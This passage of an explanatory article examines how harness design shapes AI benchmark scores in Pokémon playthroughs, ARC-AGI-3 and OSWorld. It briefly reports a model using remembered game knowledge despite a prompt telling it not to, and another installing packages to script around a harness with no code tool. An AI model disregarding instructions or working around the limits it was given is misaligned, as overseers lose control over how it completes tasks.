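Claude finally beat Pokémon Red in May 2026, with Opus 4.7. This model could see the floor switches in the game's last cave, where the player has to push boulders onto them. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had been stuck in that cave for months, apparently because it couldn't see the switches.

Hershey had changed the harness too. He gave Opus 4.7 tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, and let it send longer sequences of button presses. In earlier updates he had removed some help, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play. According to *A Year Late*, Opus 4.7 saw the switches without zooming in, which suggests that the model's vision made the difference. But some viewers recalled that Opus 4.6 had sometimes noticed the switches but dismissed them as decoration. Nobody had run Opus 4.6 in the new harness,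 so the cause remained unclear. The longer button sequences also made the new model's step count look better.

Gemini's harness had been shrinking too. By about March 2026, Gemini had finished Pokémon Blue without the minimap, the ready-made pathfinder or the data on walkable tiles, although it could still write its own pathfinding code.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, in a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model worked from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even in harnesses that offered more help. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished FireRed on a public stream in a vision-only harness.

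These runs are much better evidence about the models than the 2025 streams were. Fable 5 did more with less help, so extra help from the harness can't explain the improvement over earlier Claude models. The vision problem that dominated *Research Notes* is no longer a barrier to finishing this game. Neither company's announcement gives the number of attempts, the number of steps or the cost, so the runs show that the models can finish the game but not how reliably or efficiently.

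A finished game alone reveals little about how much of the playing the model did. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a September run that took under a week. Jev, which is not a language model, picked each move from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. Someone or something had to produce that list, and working out the options is a large part of playing Pokémon.

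### What the model already knew

A model may have already memorised the map that a harness withholds. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), the blogger Qingze Hu describes running into this problem while trying to reproduce Anthropic's result.

Hu first examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that just one showed the model only screenshots. Some were advertised as having human-like vision but gave the model coordinates from the game's memory. Hu's own harness gave Fable 5 one enlarged screenshot per turn, the model's own notes, and a single tool for pressing buttons. Every 20 turns, the model summarised its history and the harness discarded the rest. The design of this harness still gave the model some help. Hu later concluded in *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* that the note-taking rule had been doing part of the task for the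 model, and changed the rule.

Fable 5 played a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and was on the road to the next town when it reached the 2,000-turn limit. Hu says the game ran in real time, but according to the model's prompt, the game advanced only when the model acted. The game's clock also moved only 19 minutes in nearly seven hours, so the game may in effect have been pausing. Either way, this single run supports the claim that Fable 5 can play from screenshots, though the run covered only about a tenth of the game.

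Hu then read the model's reasoning. On turn 78, just after choosing its first creature, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle, and that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in Viridian City. The model didn't receive the parcel until turn 219. It couldn't have learned that name from the screen, so the name must have come from training data, which is full of guides to this game. The prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, not to rely on its memory of Pokémon.

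Recalled knowledge of the game comes from the model, not the harness, so the result is still Fable 5's own. But that knowledge changes what the result predicts, because a model that can recall the plot and rough layout needs vision mainly for the details and may do much worse in an unfamiliar game.

*The Brave Wanderer* (Hu, 2026) tested this with *Pokémon Edición Team Rocket*, a fan-made game from January 2026 for which the model is unlikely to have seen a guide. The model, harness and 2,000-turn limit were the same as before.

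| | FireRed | Team Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in estimated human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens the model produced | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in its output | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |

Fable 5 still learned the menus, won a rematch with a plan it had written after losing, and worked out some of the map's rules. Its main weakness was navigation. On turn 456 it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team. On turn 1,570 a character sent it there, and almost 400 turns later it was still guessing where the building was.

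The comparison is suggestive, but the games differ in more than how well Fable 5 knew them. The fan-made game opens in a maze-like warehouse that is harder to navigate than FireRed's first town, and Hu ran each game once. The fan-made game also wasn't entirely new to Fable 5, which recognised a location reused from FireRed. The threefold gap in playing time is a fairer measure than the tenfold gap Hu gives in the share of the story completed, which mostly reflects how much longer the fan-made game is.

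In another run, on Pokémon Crystal, an official game with plenty of guides, Fable 5 failed to get past the first road in 763 turns and three restarts. Hu argues that its memory of Crystal was vaguer, but the road's layout may have been difficult. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) reports that the model knew Sapphire as well as it knew FireRed and progressed faster. By then Hu had loosened the instructions on notes and button presses, so the harness may have contributed to the faster progress.

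Hu proposes a next experiment that would separate knowledge from difficulty more cleanly by keeping FireRed's graphics and rules but rearranging the map. A model relying on remembered routes would then go the wrong way. Another solution is to write new games that no guide covers, as ARC-AGI-3's designers did.

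## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, created ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games with new rules. When it launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a second harness, which gave it no hints or tools but preserved more of its earlier work, and Astra scored 99.9%.

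### The interface

Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell, depending on the game. The game waits for a move and then returns the new grid, or a sequence of grids if something is moving across it.

The games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also avoided resemblance to existing games, so a model shouldn't be able to recall a guide the way Fable 5 did in Pokémon FireRed. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

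People see the grid as a coloured picture and press keys or buttons, while models receive it as text, along with the current level. To click on a cell, a model gives two coordinates between 0 and 63. If its reply doesn't fit the required format, ARC Prize's harness prompts the model again and doesn't count the failed reply as an action, so a formatting error is unlikely to ruin a run.

The system prompt at launch was five short sentences. It told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that it should reply with an action. It ended with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

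That covered only the visible reply. Most current models reason privately before replying, and the harness discarded this reasoning after each action. A model might discover that a blue block opens a door and then reply only "up". On the next turn, its context would contain "up" but not the discovery. To keep the discovery, the model had to write it into its reply, and the prompt only hinted at this. ARC Prize later reworded the prompt to invite such notes explicitly, as it announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

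### The score

The score for each level compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 12 scores about 69% and one that takes 20 scores 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human to agent actions because it thought 50% was too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. To save money, it stops the agent at five times the human baseline, so an agent that needs more than 50 actions in this example scores zero. An agent that beats the baseline scores slightly more than 100% for the level, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%.

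Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5. Suppose an agent understands such a game as well as a person does, but its harness gradually drops what it has learned, so it has to keep testing rules it had already found:

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions (human: 10) | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 69% |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 44% |
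| 4 | 4 | 20 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | Stopped at 50 | 0% |

The agent finishes four of the five levels but scores only 31% for the game. With its memory intact, the same model could have scored 100%. Forgetting lowers scores especially sharply in this benchmark because the later levels depend most on what the player learned earlier and also count the most toward the score.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. The baseline excludes people who gave up, so a score of 100% represents a typical successful player rather than a typical tester. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

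The baseline was originally the second-best player's action count. ARC Prize switched to the median to reduce the effect of luck, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. If the second-best player took 8 actions and the median player took 10, this change alone would raise the score of an agent that took 12 from 44% to 69%.

Scoring counts only actions that reach the game, not reasoning or tool calls, so agents that can plan with code have a large advantage. The harness also gives models no description of the scoring, so a model that experiments freely loses points for something it had no particular reason to avoid.

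### The case against task-specific harnesses

ARC Prize's original policy was to report official scores with no harness. In practice this meant a minimal harness.

ARC Prize argued that general intelligence means coping with problems nobody has prepared the system for. Someone who knows the games can build strategies into a harness, and the score then partly measures that person's intelligence. A harness can even replay a person's moves, and ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games this way.

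It also had some experimental evidence. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on all 25. A team at Duke University built one that let the model run Python code on the record of the game, so it could look up or compare old frames without holding the whole history in its context. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without it.

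ARC Prize concluded that the text format isn't what holds models back, since Opus 4.6 could read TR87 well enough to play it almost as efficiently as a person. It also concluded that success with a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, so such harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards general intelligence.

The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. TR87 is not among the three games the researchers worked with, so the harness carried over to at least one other game. Two games are too few to show how common each outcome was. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar agent by the same four Duke researchers, with a self-reported score of 50.2% across the public set. The approach therefore seems to have worked on a good share of the games, though far from all.

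The Duke harness mainly gave models better access to what had happened earlier. That left open whether they would improve if the harness simply stopped discarding their own work.

### OpenAI changes two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Semi-Private set, the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize had already reviewed 160 runs by two earlier models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and that review prompted OpenAI to read some of Sol's attempts.

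Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress. It could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but the harness discarded its private reasoning every turn, so Sol had to work out the game again before each move.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than 42 frames fit. One level of the game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions, so a model playing as efficiently would lose the start of the level before reaching the end.

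OpenAI rebuilt the harness with its Responses API, which it recommends to developers. It first turned on retained reasoning, and Sol then spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Next, OpenAI replaced truncation with compaction, so the harness summarised old messages instead of dropping them. This helped Sol keep what it had learned over longer games. The context limit changed from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, but the amount of context stayed about the same because the grids use about one token per character.

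With both settings on, Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The improvement came from letting Sol build on its earlier work. The new harness included no information about how the games worked.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and because these games are public, Sol could have been trained on them. But that training would have helped in both harnesses, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI reported one score for the two settings together, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

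OpenAI also pointed out that it trains its models with retained reasoning and uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The official harness therefore tested Sol under conditions quite unlike those it was trained in. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. One point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style API that lacked features available for Claude. If so, the same harness may have helped Sol less than Claude.

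### GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested both approaches itself. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Semi-Private scores and costs for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies:

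| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

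The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At high effort the harnesses are 45 points apart, and at max effort 36.

Effort matters a lot in the Standard harness, where scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. This is probably because effort can partly make up for missing memory. In the Standard harness, a model that thinks longer can reconstruct more of the game each turn and may write better notes. In the Provider Adapter, the model can work out a rule once and build on it.

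Runs at higher effort also tended to cost less, probably because Astra needed fewer actions, so the harness sent it the growing history fewer times. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The most surprising results are those with reasoning turned off. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter score is even 34 points above Astra's best result in the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. If the setting really turns off private reasoning, there was none to retain, so retained reasoning can't explain the gap between the two reasoning-off scores. Compaction might, or some other difference in how the harnesses handle the conversation. Runs with only retained reasoning or only compaction would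 help settle this, but the published runs have both or neither.

In the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with reasoning turned off as with low reasoning effort. With reasoning off, it may have worked through more of the problem in its visible replies, which this harness preserves. Some of the difference could be chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

Astra's notes were unusually precise. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record an ordered plan for moving two mechanisms, which it identified by their colour numbers. In another it recorded the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. Notes are a model's main way of preserving an idea in the Standard harness, so a model that understood the games equally well but kept poorer notes would score lower.

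In the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Across the public and Semi-Private games, Astra succeeded in both harnesses on 167 combinations of game and effort level. For these, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Its runs were also about 3.7 times faster overall.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later noted that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, so most of the apparent gain remains without the better memory.

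TNW's headline overstates the harness's role by crediting it, and not the model, with the 99.9%. The Provider Adapter supplied no solutions or strategies. It let Astra keep using what it had worked out, and a weaker model would have had less useful work to keep. Running Sol in the Provider Adapter on the same games would show how much the benefit depends on the model, but the only Semi-Private result ARC Prize lists for Sol is 7.8%.

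### Two harnesses for two questions

ARC Prize responded to these results that the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, where each model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

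To avoid forgetting its ideas, a model in the Standard harness has to write them down before each action, but a human tester doesn't. The Provider Adapter is closer to human play in this respect, although different companies' memory features may not be equally good.

Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize now allows both harnesses and promises to label their results separately. By default, neither harness gives the model tools such as code execution. ARC Prize excludes web search because it could leak the private games.

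The policy also limits each Semi-Private run to $10,000, but all 12 of Astra's runs cost more than that. A model held to the limit could run out of budget before finishing and score lower than it would have with Astra's budget.

ARC Prize has made conflicting statements about whether the public or Semi-Private games are harder. The April 2026 paper describes the public games as deliberately easier than the private ones, including the Semi-Private set. The policy, as it stood in November, says the public games are harder than the Semi-Private ones and that ARC Prize expects higher scores on the latter. A public score therefore can't substitute for a Semi-Private one, and it's unclear whether it would need to be adjusted up or down.

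Several newer models have matched Astra or come close. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists scores of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. With scores this high, the benchmark is no longer much use for ranking the best models.

The list has no column for the harness. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result in the Provider Adapter, so at least some of the scores come from that harness. The missing information makes large gaps lower down the list hard to interpret. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static puzzles, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's model may be much worse at learning through interaction, but if ARC Prize ran it only in the Standard harness, part of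 the gap could come from memory.

### Agents that write code

Other harnesses let the model write and run programs while it plays. Agents of this kind cleared almost all of the public set in July 2026, before Astra's release. These are some of the self-reported results on the ARC Prize community leaderboard, all for the public games:

| Agent | What the harness does | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
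| Tycho | Can have a second agent build a working model of the game for planning | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | Checks proposed rules against the recorded history before using more actions | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 | Has the model write a Python version of the game, test it and plan with it | 99.0% | $400 |
| Continual Harness | Rewrites its own instructions, memory, routines and sub-agents | 20.5% | $774 |
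| OpenClaw | Provides memory and code execution | 5.2% | $2,912 |

This approach suits the scoring rule, which counts only moves in the real game. An agent with an accurate copy of the game can try thousands of moves in the copy, find a short solution and then carry it out in the real game. An agent with a good record of old frames can also check a rule against them without making any moves, whereas an agent without one might have to repeat the experiment in the real game.

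OpenClaw scored 5.2% with access to code, so code access alone is not enough for a high score. The agents at the top of the table make the model test its understanding of the rules before relying on it. The leaderboard doesn't list the agents' models, so better models may explain some of the difference.

The Continual Harness entry is a version of the system that improved Gemini 3 Pro's efficiency in Pokémon. For ARC-AGI-3, Karten and colleagues made it review its approach after every game over and every completed level. They also gave each memory a confidence rating from 1 to 5, so the agent would be less likely to treat a guess as an established rule.

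ARC Prize tested Astra in a code-writing harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for navigation, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

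Developers don't always make these differences clear. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* calls its harness "minimal", the same word ARC Prize uses for the Standard harness.

Extra machinery does not always help. ARC Prize (2026) reported that one prize-winning entry in its competition for open-source agents had its best run with all of the extra machinery turned off. Its developer also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the competition score, which comes from private games.

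## OSWorld: using a computer by screen, by text or by code

ARC Prize can decide whether an agent in ARC-AGI-3 can write code. This is much harder to control on an ordinary desktop computer, because any agent with a keyboard can open a terminal (a window for typing commands) and run a script. In OSWorld, a popular benchmark for computer use, an agent can often finish the same task by clicking through menus, running a script or calling a ready-made tool, and the scorer checks only the result.

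*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The tasks use everyday programs such as the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice office suite. In one task, the agent must delete any cookies that Amazon has saved. The harness starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in a prepared state, and after the run a script checks whether the cookies are gone.

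### Showing the screen and acting on it

The simplest observation is a screenshot. The model has to find the right button in the image and give its position in pixels. It can choose the right button and still fail by clicking next to it.

An accessibility tree describes the screen as text. It lists windows, buttons and fields with their names, positions and sizes, and programs provide it mainly for the screen readers that blind people use. A model can get the exact position of the "Save" button from the tree without a screenshot. But some programs support the tree poorly, and the tree for a busy screen can be tens of thousands of tokens long.

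Numbered marks, also called Set-of-Mark, combine the two. The harness draws a numbered box around each element in the screenshot, the model answers with a number, and the harness clicks on that box. The model no longer has to work out coordinates, but it can't click on a point that has no box, such as a particular spot in a photograph.

In OSWorld, the model acts through a mouse and keyboard. The model writes short commands such as click(300, 540), and the harness runs them with pyautogui, a Python package that controls both devices. The model can also wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. Other harnesses also let the model run code directly, or give it tools that do a whole operation in one call.

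Xie and colleagues compared the ways of showing the screen with the models of the time, which had at most 15 steps per task. These are the overall success rates:

| Model | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Both | Numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V where there are images) | 5.3% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
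| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4% | Not tested | 4.4% | 6.7% |

The accessibility tree more than doubled the scores of the two OpenAI models but didn't help Gemini. GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with screenshots and lost to it with numbered marks, although each gap was ten tasks or fewer. Xie and colleagues suspected that marks can hurt because a desktop has so many elements. For example, every cell in a spreadsheet may get its own box.

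All these scores are very low. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and an agent gets full marks for recognising this. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore have scored 8.1%, more than any model managed from screenshots. People who didn't know the software completed 72% of the tasks.

The models' success also depended on how the screen looked. An agent with numbered marks succeeded 51% of the time on 28 tasks that it did well on. Moving the window, shrinking it or cluttering the screen with other programs cut its success rate to between 15% and 37%.

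This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Xie and colleagues expected screenshots alone to prevail eventually because they work with any program. Almost none of the leading entries on the current leaderboard use the accessibility tree.

### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the 361 tasks that most evaluators use. The other eight need Google Drive, which is hard to set up. One reviewer classified every task and a second checked a random sample. Epoch AI found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal. In another 30%, it could replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts.

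In one of these tasks, the agent must fill every blank cell in B1:E30 of an open spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would look through the 120 cells for gaps and copy the values down. An agent that works this way has to read the grid correctly, select the right cells and avoid overwriting anything else.

An agent that writes code needs the screen only to find out which file is open. A few lines of Python can then load the file, go down each column, fill each empty cell with the value above it, and save. This also handles consecutive blanks, because the script has already filled the first one when it reaches the second. Using a script doesn't lower the agent's score.

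After the script edits the file, LibreOffice still has the old version open, so saving from its window could overwrite the script's changes. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built environments that combine the screen with a command line and added software that refreshes the window after such edits.

Success on this task shows that the agent can understand the request, find the file and write a correct script, but it may give almost no evidence of whether the agent can click the right cell. Removing the code tool from the harness doesn't fully solve this problem. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for spreadsheets even though its harness had no code tool.

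A high enough score does require skill with the screen. A model that passes every task in both of Epoch AI's groups, which make up 45% of the benchmark, must still pass about three quarters of the remaining tasks to score 86% overall. A score of 45%, however, could come from a model that is good at scripting but can hardly use a mouse.

Other features of the tasks affect the score. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of them. In one, the agent has to search for a hire car from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but it passes only if the pick-up and return times are noon, which isn't in the instructions. About 10% of tasks rely on live websites, which can change. Many instructions are ambiguous, so the agent has to guess what the author meant.

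XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, also revised most of the task instructions in July 2025 and roughly another 10% after that. If the changes made broken tasks solvable, scores would rise even without better models. Epoch AI concludes that a near-perfect score would mean a model can do simple, realistic tasks in common open-source programs on Linux. Most of these tasks take a person only a few minutes.

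### Changing the step limit or the harness

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced the July 2025 revision, called OSWorld-Verified. The lab either runs submitted agents itself under uniform settings or checks the records of trusted institutions. The official page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, separates models that work alone from agentic frameworks, which combine one or more models in a structured workflow. The scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the lab's official workbook.

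Some models appear several times with different step limits:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

Every model gained from the first increase, but only Sonnet 4.5 and o3 clearly gained from the second. Most of these figures come from single runs. Where the lab repeated a test, the standard deviation was at most 2.2 points, so Sonnet 4's small drop is probably noise.

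Long tasks probably don't explain all of the gain. According to an analysis that Epoch AI cites, most tasks need fewer than ten basic actions, and only about 12% need more than 20. Yet Sonnet 4.5 scored 15 points higher with a limit of 50 steps than with a limit of 15. It probably used many of the extra steps to look around and correct mistakes.

The step limit also changes how models compare, and a tight limit can hide a model's ability to recover from errors. Sonnet 4.5 is 4 points ahead of OpenCUA-72B, a model trained specifically for computer use, with 15 steps and 18 points ahead with 100.

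The harness made an even bigger difference to o3:

| Set-up | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| o3 in GTA1 | Not listed | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| o3 in Agent S2.5 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |

o3 did far better with 15 steps in a framework than with 100 steps alone. Only one of the three frameworks, GTA1, had a separate channel for code, so code can't explain most of the difference.

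More likely, o3 was bad at locating what it needed to click. In a typical framework, one model plans the action ("click the Save button") and a second model, called a grounder, finds the button's position in the screenshot. o3 could evidently plan much better than its score alone suggested. But the grounder is also a trained network, so these harnesses add more than ordinary software. The 56% is the combined result of o3, the grounder and the workflow, and it would be wrong to credit the whole 33-point gain to clever prompting or memory.

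Extra attempts can also raise scores. The framework Agent S3 averaged 62.6% with GPT-5 over ten runs. When it made ten attempts at each task and chose the best one, it scored 69.9%.

The advantage of frameworks has since shrunk. In early August 2025, the best framework on the leaderboard scored 60.8% and the best model working alone scored 43.9%. A year later, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using screenshots, mouse and keyboard, while the leading framework, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2% and also had a code channel. The leaderboard doesn't list the model used in that framework, so the 4-point gap can't be attributed to its harness alone.

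Claude Sonnet 4.6 allows a better comparison. It scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in Pointer Agent, a framework that also had a code channel. This 9-point gain is much smaller than o3's, but Sonnet 4.6 had less room to improve. Pointer Agent removed about a third of Sonnet 4.6's failures, while Agent S2.5 removed 43% of o3's. Errors in the tasks may also keep the best scores close together, since agents can't reliably pass a broken task. So the gain shrank partly because models see and aim better, and partly because they have fewer solvable tasks left to pass.

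### The same tasks with different actions

The leaderboard mixes frameworks that differ in many ways. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) changed mainly the actions. They kept OSWorld's tasks and ran every model in the same basic harness, first with mouse and keyboard only and then with ready-made tools added. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes at least four steps on the screen but one tool call.

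The averages over three runs, with a limit of 50 steps, were:

| Model | Screen only | Screen and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Tools roughly doubled the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were poor at using the screen. They did little for Sonnet 4, which already used the screen well, so its lead over Gemini fell from 27 points to 16. Qwen2.5-VL was just as poor at using the screen but gained almost nothing from tools, so a model also needs some skill to benefit from them.

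Jia and colleagues had also marked in advance the 250 tasks where a tool should save effort. On these, o3's score rose from 10.7% to 28.9%, while on the other 111 it stayed at about 17%. This is good evidence that the tools caused the gain.

The gain may be smaller on new tasks, though. The researchers had o3 write programs to solve OSWorld's own tasks and turned 72 of the successful ones into tools. They added 192 tools from existing collections, then removed duplicates and any that were too specific to one task, leaving 158. The remaining tools may still suit OSWorld unusually well.

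Giving an agent more tools can lower its score. The harness normally offered only the tools relevant to the program in use. With a 15-step limit, Gemini's score fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when the harness offered all 158.

Jia and colleagues also report that models which use tools more often succeed more often. Their "tool invocation rate" is poor evidence for this, because an agent gets credit for choosing the right tool only if it also completes the task. The rate therefore can't exceed the success rate, and the two would tend to rise together even if choosing tools well made no difference.

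*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of action completely. It gave agents using the screen (the graphical user interface, or GUI) and agents using the command-line interface (CLI) the same 440 tasks in 18 programs, with the same starting states and scorers. Screen agents could use only mouse and keyboard. Command-line agents could change things only through a ready-made set of commands for each program, and their instructions forbade them to write scripts that edit files directly.

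The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of tasks, and the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 48.2%. The gap was larger when the same model used both interfaces. GPT-5.4 passed 24.3% with commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% by screen and 24.3% with commands.

Most of this gap probably comes from missing commands. The original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the scorers' checks. In the audio editor Audacity, for example, agents had no dependable command for adding chapter labels, which are easy to add on the screen. When the researchers had the commands repaired to cover every check, GPT-5.5's score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the scorers to decide what to repair, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what the model would score with an ordinary set of commands.

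This result is consistent with Epoch AI's spreadsheet example, where the agent wins by writing its own script. Zhou and colleagues forbade that, so their study tests how well an agent works with a fixed set of commands, and the score depends heavily on who wrote them.

Some tasks suit one interface better. Command-line agents could build a four-page diagram directly, while screen agents ran out of steps after drawing part of it. On web tasks, the best screen agent scored 88.2% and the best command-line agent 35.3%, with no improvement after the repairs. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 17 web tasks, so these scores are weak evidence about browsing in general. Results may also differ on websites that offer their own programming interfaces. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that use such interfaces.

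Telling screen agents exactly which menus to use did little to raise their pass rates. On 176 tasks, detailed directions cut GPT-5.4's average time from 397 to 315 seconds but raised its pass rate only from 59.7% to 60.2%, so it evidently failed mostly for reasons other than not knowing the procedure.

Commands are usually faster. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 622 seconds per task with the screen and 141 seconds with commands and scripts. *OpenComputer* still concludes that seeing the screen was useful, even though its tasks were chosen so that a command-line agent could do them.

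### Agents that mix the two

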